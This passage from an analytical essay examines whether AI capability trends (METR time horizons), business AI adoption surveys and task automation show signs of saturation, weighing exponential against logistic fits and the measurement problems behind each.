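f(x) = σ(x − α) σ(x − 2α) ⋯ σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Before any component slows, each contributes a growth rate of 1, so f grows like e^(kx). Every time a component passes its inflection point, the growth rate of the product falls by about 1. With three components, for example, it goes from 3 to 2, then to 1 and finally to zero. In the middle phase, f is approximately

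exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

On a logarithmic scale, this is a parabola that steadily flattens. After the last inflection point, f stays between 25% and 100% of its ceiling.

The theorem is correct that a product of finitely many curves that each have a ceiling must have a ceiling too. But it assumes that AI progress has a fixed list of components. That is an empirical question still in dispute, and the successive generations of processors described earlier show how long the list can become. The simplified product's relative growth rate also can only fall, while METR's trend became steeper after 2024. The fitted model can produce such a rise because its reasoning term adds almost nothing at first and then multiplies the total.

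Ge and colleagues are fairly open about these limits. They write that data alone cannot rule out either exponential growth or a plateau, that the multiplicative assumption needs much more validation, and that their two-component model leaves out other causes of progress, such as better data. They present it as a plausible alternative, not a forecast. *Position*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has a more confident full title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats that the inflection point has passed and that the aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

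Under the two-component model, time horizons closely follow METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026, then level off. If that trend doubles every seven months and passes near o3 and GPT-5, it reaches about six and a half hours in early July. But METR had already measured about 12 hours in February and probably at least 16 in May, so both curves were too low before they were supposed to separate.

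Evidence for the months after July is thinner. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's original plot as ending with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so there are no later measurements on the same tasks to show whether growth has slowed. In its November update, described below, METR found continued exponential growth on a wider set of tasks. That counts against a plateau at the level Ge and colleagues projected, though a plateau at a much higher level remains possible.

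### Four trends that fit equally well

The failure of one logistic curve doesn't show that growth is exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) tests how much METR's data can show about the shape of the trend. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. Unlike METR's method, this allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

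Moss then tried four different paths for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. Ability in his model corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. All four paths predicted the success rates about equally well. The table gives his average estimates of when the 50% horizon will reach one month of human work and when it will reach 125 years.

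| Path of ability | Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-shaped | levels off | almost never | almost never |

The three paths without a ceiling differ by ten months for the nearer target and by more than two and a half years for the distant one. The 95% interval for the linear path to 125 years (June 2031 to October 2033) leaves out this uncertainty about which path is right. The interval is too narrow even if the path is linear, because Moss treated the human times as exact.

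The power law allowed for growth faster or slower than exponential, and Moss found no evidence that growth was slower. The S-shaped curve must slow eventually, but it fitted as well as the others because nearly all of its slowing can come after the period the data cover. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. His estimate of that date hardly differed from his starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

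Someone from METR replied that data from before 2024 would fit some of these shapes badly. Moss then added the older models, and the four paths still scored about equally. But the longer series had a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, and no smooth curve fit it well. The best-fitting break in Ho and colleagues' capability scale was also in the spring of 2024. A change of regime may therefore describe the whole period better than any single curve. If so, data from before 2024 are of little use for predicting what comes next.

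Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. A few unusually hard tasks pull down the average success rate at any given length, so a model reaches 80% success only on much shorter tasks. A statistician who works with METR agreed with the definition, but his own model gave 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The dispute affects estimates of what AI can do reliably today more than it affects long-range forecasts, because the correction lowers the whole series without changing its slope much. The correction delays Moss's dates for 80% success by 20 months on the linear path and by 10 to 14 months on the power-law and quadratic paths.

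### When the tasks run out

METR can measure an AI's 50% horizon precisely only if the AI fails many of the test tasks. When an AI solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than any METR tested, so METR has to extrapolate the success curve to estimate it.

This greatly reduces precision. The table converts an AI's success rate on tasks that take people 16 hours into a 50% horizon, using the curve slope implied by Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

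| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 70% | 43 hours |
| 80% | 80 hours |
| 90% | 205 hours |
| 95% | 490 hours |

If there are twenty such tasks, solving one more raises the success rate by 5 percentage points. Going from 90% to 95% multiplies the estimated horizon by 2.4, which equals four and a half months of progress at the recent pace. Luck on a single task can therefore make progress appear to speed up or stall.

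Faulty tasks cause the opposite problem. If one of the twenty tasks is broken and no AI can complete it, the success rate cannot exceed 95%, however capable the models become. The estimated horizon would then flatten near 490 hours, and a logistic curve fitted to the series would show a ceiling caused by the test rather than by a limit on AI capability.

METR tried to stay ahead of this by adding longer tasks, because, as it explains, contractors had completed most of the original ones in 8 hours or less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the January 2026 update raised the number of tasks estimated at 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. The update also removed some flawed tasks. But the larger set soon had too few hard tasks too, and in May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it added its warning about horizons above 16 hours.

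The upper end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end, a gap equal to over a year of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Comparisons between models are more precise, because all the models attempt the same tasks and their estimates share many of the same errors. Even so, nobody could have detected the small early bend of a logistic curve from one or two such estimates.

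Fast growth leaves little time to collect more data. If the time horizon followed a logistic curve with an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, it would go from a fifth of its ceiling to the midpoint in about seven months. More than six months passed between METR's last addition to the original plot and the November update, and a gap that long could take up most of this warning period.

Statistical choices also matter more near the end of the scale. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that pulls extreme estimates towards more moderate ones and has the most effect where the data are weakest. Nguyen and Fithian describe work that Alexander Barry did for METR that month, which found that success curves predict results on unseen tasks better if every AI has the same slope, b. A shared slope helps because an AI that passes nearly every task has few failures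 that can be used to estimate its own slope.

### Errors in the human times

The longest tasks also have the least reliable human completion times. The statistician who replied to Moss wrote that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. The rest are estimates. He recalled hearing that, when tasks had both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

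In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

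The slope is more robust than the level because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Such an error would also multiply the ceiling of any curve fitted to the same data by that factor, so Opus 4.6 would still be about 3.5 times the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' fit.

Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned more skilled people to harder tasks, which can't be checked with the public data. If so, the recorded times understate the length of long tasks relative to short ones. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of recent models the most, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. A bias in the opposite direction, such as experts overestimating how long the longest tasks take, would make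 growth look faster than it is.

### Task length and difficulty

Even if the human times were perfect, equal percentage increases in task length may not add equal difficulty. METR's success curve assumes that they do, so that going from 3 to 30 minutes adds as much difficulty for an AI as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with length. They found that it rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes.

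A small improvement is enough to move an AI's horizon from one end of that flat stretch to the other. The stretch mainly affects GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's on all 12 measures they used, and most of the gain came from these mid-range systems.

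They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon, rescaled to match METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's line may therefore track ability more closely than task length. That would make the steady trend a better measure of progress but a weaker guide to how long a task AI can do.

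The same reasoning implies that the time horizon can grow more slowly even if ability keeps rising at the same rate. The horizon's growth rate is the rate at which ability rises, divided by how steeply difficulty rises with the logarithm of task length. Suppose ability rises steadily and the horizon doubles every four months. If difficulty rises twice as steeply beyond 30 hours as it does below, the horizon will double only every eight months past that point. If difficulty instead stayed flat for a stretch beyond 30 hours, the horizon would jump. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of task length to continue beyond the present tasks, which go up to about 30 hours.

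One suggested way to check for saturation is to plot difficulty against task length, and also each AI's chance of success at several fixed lengths. If the horizon grows more slowly while estimated ability keeps rising at its old rate, the cause is probably the way difficulty changes with length. If ability growth slows too, the models may really be improving more slowly, although ability estimates also become unreliable once an AI solves almost everything.

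### Longer tasks and matters of judgement

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, addressed the measurement ceiling by adding some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. This is better evidence against an early plateau than more results from the nearly exhausted original set would have been, because the new tasks extend beyond the old range. But the human times for the added long tasks are again estimates.

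The models did much worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference. It works best when a program can check an answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue.

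Poor results on these tasks do not mean that progress on them has levelled off, because a single measurement cannot show how fast a capability is improving. METR found in earlier work that time horizons in several other fields followed similar exponential trends from very different starting points. But those trends also came mostly from tasks with clear answers. In one of the fields, video understanding, the time a task takes humans poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed, so a time horizon means less there.

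The difference between the two kinds of task matters for any forecast of automation based on METR's trend. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter than benchmark trends imply. A horizon measured on well-specified software tasks could keep doubling for years while the tasks that need judgement hold back the automation of whole jobs. METR would have to repeat its November tests on several generations of models to find out whether performance on those tasks is improving exponentially, more slowly or hardly at all.

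## Is the adoption of AI levelling off?

The share of US firms that use AI was still rising in autumn 2026. It rose from about 17% in November 2025 to 25% a year later, and grew faster towards the end of that period than at the start. Analysts saw a plateau among large firms in summer 2025, and adoption looked flat again in early 2026, but growth resumed both times. A survey of workers recorded a sharp fall in August 2026, and it is too early to tell whether that will last.

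### The main series

The US Census Bureau runs the official series, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It divides about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets the survey once every 12 weeks. The main AI question is whether the business used AI in any of its business functions in the past two weeks. About one business in ten responds, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, so each survey gets roughly 20,000 responses. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every result for this question, from 17.3% for the two weeks ending 16 November 2025 to 25.0% for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026.

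The Real-Time Population Survey asks employed adults aged 18 to 64, rather than firms, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that the share who do rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* gives 40.5% for August 2026.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives for its Survey of Business Uncertainty and weights their firms by employment. By the end of 2025 it had asked them about AI only once, that November, so its figure of 78% cannot show a trend.

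Ramp, a company that handles business spending, counts a customer as an adopter if it paid for an AI product or service during the month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the share of Ramp's customers that were adopters in October 2026 as 56.8%.

In the European Union, the share of firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 8.0% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

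| Series | Who counts | What counts as adoption | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US employers, one firm one vote | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | The same firms, large ones counting for more | The same | 32% (November 2025 to January 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Uses generative AI for their job | 40.5% (August 2026) |
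| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US firms, weighted by employment | An executive reports that the firm uses AI | 78% (November 2025) |
| Ramp | US businesses that use Ramp | Paid for AI during the month | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| Eurostat | EU firms with at least ten employees | Uses AI | 20.0% (2025) |

### Why the levels differ

Allen thinks the gap exists mainly because the surveys sample different firms and count them differently. Almost 90% of the Census Bureau's responses come from firms with fewer than 50 employees, compared with 38% in the Survey of Business Uncertainty. But firm size can't explain most of the gap, because weighting the Census data by employment closes only a small part of it.

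Survey results probably also depend on who answers. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of the Census Bureau's respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI, and staff may use it without telling anyone. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment, more than the share of firms reporting AI in a business function. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, and that firms answering the Census Bureau may still think the question is about substantial use.

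Ramp's figure is high even though its data exclude free tools and AI features built into other software (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026). Either its customers must be unusually keen on AI, or counting a single payment as adoption must be a looser test than the Census question. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an even higher figure from a McKinsey survey that drew heavily on large companies. Nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use at their organisations, but 36% of respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

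Between December 2025 and October 2026, the Census share rose from 17.8% to 24.6%, a relative increase of 38%, while Ramp's rose from 46.6% to 56.8%, an increase of 22%. On a log-odds scale with a ceiling of 100%, both rose by 0.41. Ramp's customers could therefore be on the same logistic curve as other US firms, almost three years ahead. One match over ten months is weak evidence for that, but the match does mean that Ramp's slower percentage growth is no sign of a ceiling below 100%.

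### The change of question

Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's reasons for changing the question. Some respondents did not think of their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no, then described using AI for hiring or accounting when an interviewer followed up.

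According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data*, the share of firms using AI averaged about 10% in the last four surveys with the old question and 18% in the first four with the new one. The share planning to use it within six months rose from 14% to 21%. Hardly any of this was real growth, since growth at the previous year's rate would have added only about 0.6 percentage points in the six weeks between the last survey with the old question and the first with the new one.

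A forecaster who joined the two series would see a surge followed by a slowdown, which looks like the middle of an S-shaped curve. The joined series gives about 10% in September 2025, an average of 17.9% for the 12 weeks to late January 2026 and 18.9% for the 12 weeks to mid-April. Because these periods are almost equally spaced, the three-value formula introduced earlier can be used, and it gives a ceiling of 19.0%. Every reading since late March has been above that ceiling.

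Multiplying the old series by a constant would not fix the problem, because the jump was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. Fitting each series separately is safest, although it leaves only two years of data for the old question and one for the new.

The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, this time because of a presidential order. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share dipped from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey with the new term, but successive surveys go to different panels. The panel that gave 24.2% had given 21.8% twelve weeks earlier. Its gain of 2.4 points was close to the average gain of 2.5 points in the six surveys before the change, so the new term has had no obvious effect so far.

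### What the old series implied about the ceiling

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives the old series' first reading, for September 2023, as 3.7%. Allen reports growth of 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies 5.7% in September 2024 and 9.6% in September 2025. Relative growth therefore rose from 54% in the first year to 68% in the second, and the formula gives no ceiling.

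The table shows how the result would change with a different middle value.

| Share in September 2024 | Growth in the first year | Growth in the second year | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (official) | 54% | 68% | none |
| 6.0% | 62% | 60% | 110% |
| 6.1% | 65% | 57% | 36% |
| 6.3% | 70% | 52% | 19% |
| 6.6% | 78% | 45% | 14% |

With 20,000 responses, the standard error of a share near 6% is about 0.17 percentage points. A middle value of 6.0% gives an impossible ceiling above 100%, while a value of 6.3% implies that four in five firms will never use AI, yet the two values are less than two standard errors apart. Averaging several surveys reduces the error, but a ceiling that depends on a few tenths of a point is of little practical use.

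The old series also shows that a steady early trend can mislead. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two connected straight lines and found that growth steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. He calls the date exploratory because he chose it to fit the data. When a share rises in a straight line, a matching logistic curve is at its inflection point, so its ceiling is twice the current level. In August 2024 this would have implied a ceiling of about 11%, just before growth more than tripled.

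Sampling error is less of a problem in the European data, but the estimated ceiling still depends on the choice of curve. Annual growth in adoption slowed from 69% in 2024 to 48% in 2025. A logistic curve fitted to the three yearly values levels off at 35% of firms, while a Gompertz curve levels off at 66%.

### The fall among large firms in summer 2025

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo charted the Census data by firm size in *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* and concluded that adoption at firms with more than 250 employees was starting to slow. Using an average of six surveys, Fortune (2025) reported a fall from 13.5% to about 12% at these firms and a similar dip at smaller ones. Adoption kept rising steadily only at firms with fewer than four employees. Voronoi compared single surveys and reported a larger drop, from 15% in early June to 9% in August.

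These figures are based on only about 440 responses per survey, because about 2.2% of responses come from firms with at least 250 employees. A single reading of 13% therefore has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The fall from 15% to 9% is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between those two readings. That would be convincing if the two dates had been chosen beforehand, but the comparison starts from the highest reading.

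The fall in the six-survey average is about twice its standard error. Apollo's chart has seven size classes, which makes a false alarm in one of them more likely. But each class is made up of different firms, so sampling error is a less likely explanation for dips in several classes at once. Adoption may really have paused, or there may have been a seasonal lull.

In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* estimated that the employment-weighted share had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, and said that adoption had stagnated in other data too. A Stanford-led survey had found that generative AI use at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. In the Real-Time Population Survey, daily use at work had risen only from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later. Ramp's series had climbed to 40% in early 2025 and then levelled off, as *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In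 Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) had already reported in June.

Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. Firms with at least 250 employees account for 56% of US employment, so their sampling error alone adds about 0.9 percentage points of uncertainty to an employment-weighted share from a single survey. The measured change in daily use depends on the starting month. In Allen's numbers from the same survey, it rose from 9.1% in November 2024 to 12% in November 2025. Pixel Envy's *A Questionable A.I. Plateau* also reports a different figure, 13.8%, from the survey's own dashboard.

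The Economist acknowledged that the pause might be temporary. The spread of home computers in the United States slowed in the late 1980s before taking off in the 1990s.

Growth resumed. Ramp's share reached 46.6% in December 2025 and has risen by another ten percentage points since. The share of workers using generative AI rose in each of the next three quarters. The old series for large firms had ended, so nobody can check whether the dip would have reversed under the same question. Under the new question, Willison's six-survey average for firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October. That increase is about eight times its standard error.

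### The flat months of early 2026

In May 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau reported that AI use had "hovered between 17% and 20%" over the previous six months of data. Use had grown at firms with at least 20 employees, but the change was not statistically significant at smaller firms, or in information or finance, two sectors where use is well above the national rate.

The readings behind the bureau's description rose from 17.2% at the end of November to 19.8% in mid-April. That is fast growth in relative terms, at 15% in 20 weeks or more than 40% a year, but it looks flat on a chart that runs to 100%.

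The share was flattest from mid-December to late February, when it rose only from 17.8% to 18.2%. It also fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two successive surveys, a drop almost four times the standard error of such a difference. The 17.5% came from the same panel as November's 17.3%, so at least part of the apparent fall was a difference between panels.

Averaging six successive surveys removes this problem because it includes every panel once.

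| Twelve weeks ending | Average share of firms using AI | Increase | Increase as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | | |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 points | 28% |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 points | 50% |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 points | 64% |

Growth was slower in early 2026 than the previous year's 68%, although even the first increase is about six times its standard error. A forecaster who took that slowdown for saturation would have done so just before growth accelerated twice in a row. Surveys of workers, including the Real-Time Population Survey, did not show the same slowdown. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reports that Gallup's figure for workers using AI at least a few times a year rose from 46% to 50% in the first quarter.

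### Mixed signals since summer 2026

In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs also fell, from 45.2% in May 2026 to 40.5% in August, and the share of work hours in which they used it fell from 6.3% to 5.3%. According to the St. Louis Fed, the four surveys up to May covered nearly 14,000 workers, or about 3,500 each. If August's sample was similar, the fall in users is about four times its standard error, too large for simple sampling error to explain. It could still come from a change in who responded, since this is an online survey.

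By contrast, the firm-level shares rose. The Census share increased by almost three points between late July and early October, and Ramp's share also increased. The share in the survey of workers had fallen before, from 33.3% to 31.0% in late 2024, and then rose for six straight quarters. One more reading will not show whether adoption among workers has levelled off, but two or three low readings in a row would be the best evidence yet that it has.

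Spending shows clearer signs of slowing than adoption does. Kharazian reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers grew by 1.65% in October, equivalent to 22% a year. Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, used payments to nearly 20,000 AI businesses and found that their revenue grew at an annual rate of about 80% in the 13 weeks to early November, down from 140% a few months earlier.

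Spending can slow without growth in use slowing. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for, fell by 21% in a month. If that price covers the same purchases as the spending figure, the amount of text processed rose by almost 30%. In these data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a few heavy users could cause a slowdown in spending while the number of adopters kept growing.

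Data on a single supplier can mislead in a similar way. The share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI rose only from 36.8% in December 2025 to 40.6% in October 2026 and was flat in the last month. Over the same period, the share paying Anthropic rose from 16.7% to 44.8%. A forecaster who measured AI adoption by OpenAI's customers alone would have mistaken competition from Anthropic for saturation.

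### Have firms' plans predicted adoption better than curves?

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Unlike a fitted curve, the answers include information from firms that have not yet adopted AI.

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared these plans with actual use six months later. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and more recently close to expectations. In the third quarter of 2023, for example, plans implied that the share would grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed.

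The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports an average error of less than 2 percentage points in predicted AI use, with large differences between industries. A forecast of no change would usually have been within 2 points as well, because the national share under the old question rose by about 6 points in two years, or 1.5 points every six months.

An exponential trend is a fairer comparison. The table extends the growth rate a forecaster could have calculated at the time. The first two forecasts use the growth rate measured with the old question, and the third uses the 28% yearly rate of early 2026.

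| Forecast | Firms' plans | Exponential trend | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of 2025 to mid-2025 | 9% | 8% | about 9% |
| From the end of 2025 to mid-2026 | 21% | 23% | 21% |
| From April 2026 to early October 2026 | 22% | 22% | 24.6% |

Plans did slightly better than an exponential trend in the first two cases and just as badly in the third, but three forecasts are too few to establish that plans are more accurate. Both did much better than the logistic curve fitted across the change of question, which could never have gone above 19%.

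Plans to use AI may be more useful for spotting a change of direction. EIG, a US policy research group, notes that planned use began to rise in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until the beginning of 2025. A curve fitted to past use could not have predicted that change. When adoption dipped in summer 2025, Fortune found that plans seemed to have flattened but had not fallen with it, and adoption later grew.

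The difference between planned and current use, about 3 percentage points at the end of 2025, is therefore worth watching. If it shrank towards zero while the survey wording stayed the same, a slowdown within six months would become more likely. It would not show how high adoption will eventually go, because a firm with no plans for the next six months may still adopt AI a year or two later.

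## Where would the automation of work saturate?

The share of work that AI does can stop growing while AI keeps improving exponentially. Growth ends when no tasks are left to automate, and it may end well before that because AI fails too often, costs too much or depends on steps that only people can take. Outside AI companies, most firms still use AI to help employees with a few tasks, so their data are little help in predicting where automation would stop. At OpenAI, AI agents finish almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them, but people disagree about how far that is from doing the researchers' work.

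### A model of task lengths

Suppose that each task takes a person a fixed time, and that these times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Suppose also that AI does every task shorter than its time horizon, H, and none that is longer. The automation share is then

S = Φ(log₂(H/M)/σ)

M is the median task length, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a bell curve's area to the left of a given point. σ is the spread of task lengths, measured in doublings. If σ is 3, about two-thirds of tasks take between one-eighth and eight times the median time.

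If the horizon doubles every d months, the share takes 1.28σd months to go from 10% to 50%, and the same time to go from 50% to 90%. If the spread σ is three doublings and the horizon doubles every four months, each step takes about 15 months. The table's last column gives the ceiling a forecaster would get by matching a logistic curve to noise-free values of the share, its growth rate and its slowdown.

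| Months from the midpoint | Horizon, relative to the median task | Automation share | Ceiling of a matching logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 1/64 | 2% | 17% |
| −12 | 1/8 | 16% | 62% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 12 | 8 | 84% | 103% |
| 24 | 64 | 98% | 100% |

The horizon grows eightfold every year, while the share of tasks that AI does grows sevenfold in the first year, threefold in the second and by two-thirds in the third. From the start, the share's relative growth slows faster than a logistic curve's would. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to perfect data two years before the midpoint would therefore conclude that AI will never do more than about a sixth of tasks.

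The Remote Labor Index, the test on freelance projects described earlier, gives one measure of the spread in project length. Its projects took professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and a log-normal distribution has that ratio of mean to median if σ is about 2. In this model, the rise in the best score from 2.5% to 16.1% means the horizon on freelance work rose from about 50 minutes to three hours. METR's latest horizon on software tasks was probably at least 16 hours.

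The model gives equal weight to every task, whatever its length, while an automation share measured in hours gives long tasks more weight. If task lengths have a spread of three doublings, AI that does half of all tasks does only 2% of the hours, and it reaches half of the hours 25 months later. The climb from 10% to 90% takes the same time in both cases, so measuring in hours delays the S-shaped curve without changing its shape.

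### When AI sometimes fails

Treating every task up to the 50% horizon as automatable is too generous, because few employers would let AI do a task unchecked if it failed half the time. The table extends METR's success curve, on which 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons, to stricter standards, because METR has too few tasks to measure those horizons directly.

| Required success rate | Longest task, relative to the 50% horizon | Delay if the horizon doubles every four months |
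|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/5 | 9 months |
| 95% | 1/30 | 20 months |
| 99% | 1/200 | 31 months |

These standards delay automation but don't stop it as long as the horizon keeps growing. They become a ceiling if some failures don't depend on task length. An AI that misreads one instruction in fifty, however short the task, can never reach 99% reliability.

How much reliability an employer needs depends on the cost of checking. Let W be what it costs to have a person do the task, A the cost of the AI's attempt and V the cost of checking the result. If the AI succeeds with probability p, and a person redoes the task whenever it fails, delegating saves money when

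p > (A + V)/W

If an AI attempt costs 10% as much as having a person do the task, and checking it costs another 30%, AI is worth using when it succeeds more than 40% of the time. If checking takes as long as doing the work, AI is never worth using, however reliable it is, unless the employer stops checking. The formula assumes that the checker notices every failure. The required success rate is much higher for work where a missed error could do serious harm, such as setting a drug dose or making a bank transfer.

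Task length may also be a poor guide to what AI can do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens and colleagues tested language models on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation involves. Workers from those occupations gave the results more than 17,000 ratings. On tasks that take people three to four hours, the models' success rate at a minimally sufficient standard rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates fell only gradually as tasks got longer. The paper calls this pattern a rising tide, as opposed to a wave that hits short tasks first and long ones later.

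If that is right, AI gets better at short and long tasks together, with no moving cut-off between them, and the success rate saturates. Mertens and colleagues project average success of 80% to 95% on most text tasks by 2029 if the trend holds, with near-perfect success taking several more years. This projection describes an upper part of the curve for text work only, because their sample leaves out everything else. It also uses a low standard, since an employer may not accept a minimally sufficient result without changes.

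### From tasks to whole jobs

AI could do most of the tasks in an economy without being able to do most of the jobs. Suppose each job consists of 20 tasks, and AI can do each task with the same probability, independently of the others. When AI can do 90% of tasks, it can do all 20 in only 12% of jobs. To do all 20 in half of jobs, it must be able to do almost 97% of tasks, which happens 22 months after the midpoint in the task-length model. The tasks within a real job resemble each other, which would shorten the delay for some jobs. The delay would be much longer for any job with even one physical or legally restricted task.

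Tasks also affect each other's value. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) assumes that the qualities of a product's tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. When a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose a product requires five tasks, the worker's quality on each is proportional to the time spent on it, and machines cost nothing. The table gives the machine quality at which automating each further task becomes worthwhile, where 1 is the quality the worker achieves with time divided equally among all five.

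| Tasks automated | Machine quality needed |
|---|---|
| First | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.53 |
| Third | 0.74 |
| Fourth | 1.25 |
| Fifth | 5 |

The first of the job's five tasks is worth automating even when the machine is less than half as good as the worker, but the last only when the machine beats a worker who can spend the whole day on it. If machine quality doubled every year, the first four tasks would be automated in about 19 months, and the last would take another two years. A forecaster who watched the first four would expect the job to disappear soon.

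Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of job exposure overstate displacement if they just add up the tasks AI can do. Workers' incomes can even rise under partial automation, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. This result depends on workers being able to use the freed time productively in the same job, so it would not hold for someone who already does the remaining task as well as it needs to be done.

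Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply a similar idea to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Their key assumption is that tasks are weak links, so doing more of one task compensates poorly for doing less of another. In the extreme case, production needs all tasks in fixed proportions. In that case, if AI does a share s of the work instantly and for free, and people move to the remaining tasks, output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). It doubles when s is 50% and rises tenfold when s is 90%. Output would not rise further however much the AI improved at the tasks it already does.

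With a model calibrated to US history, Jones and Tonetti find that automation speeds up economic growth, but slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The assumption that weak links limit growth seems well founded, since economies have spent a shrinking share of income on food and manufactured goods as machines made them cheaper. The historical calibration is easier to doubt, because past machines took over tasks over decades, and the data contain no precedent for a capability that doubles every few months. If AI can soon do the weak-link tasks too, growth need not be slow.

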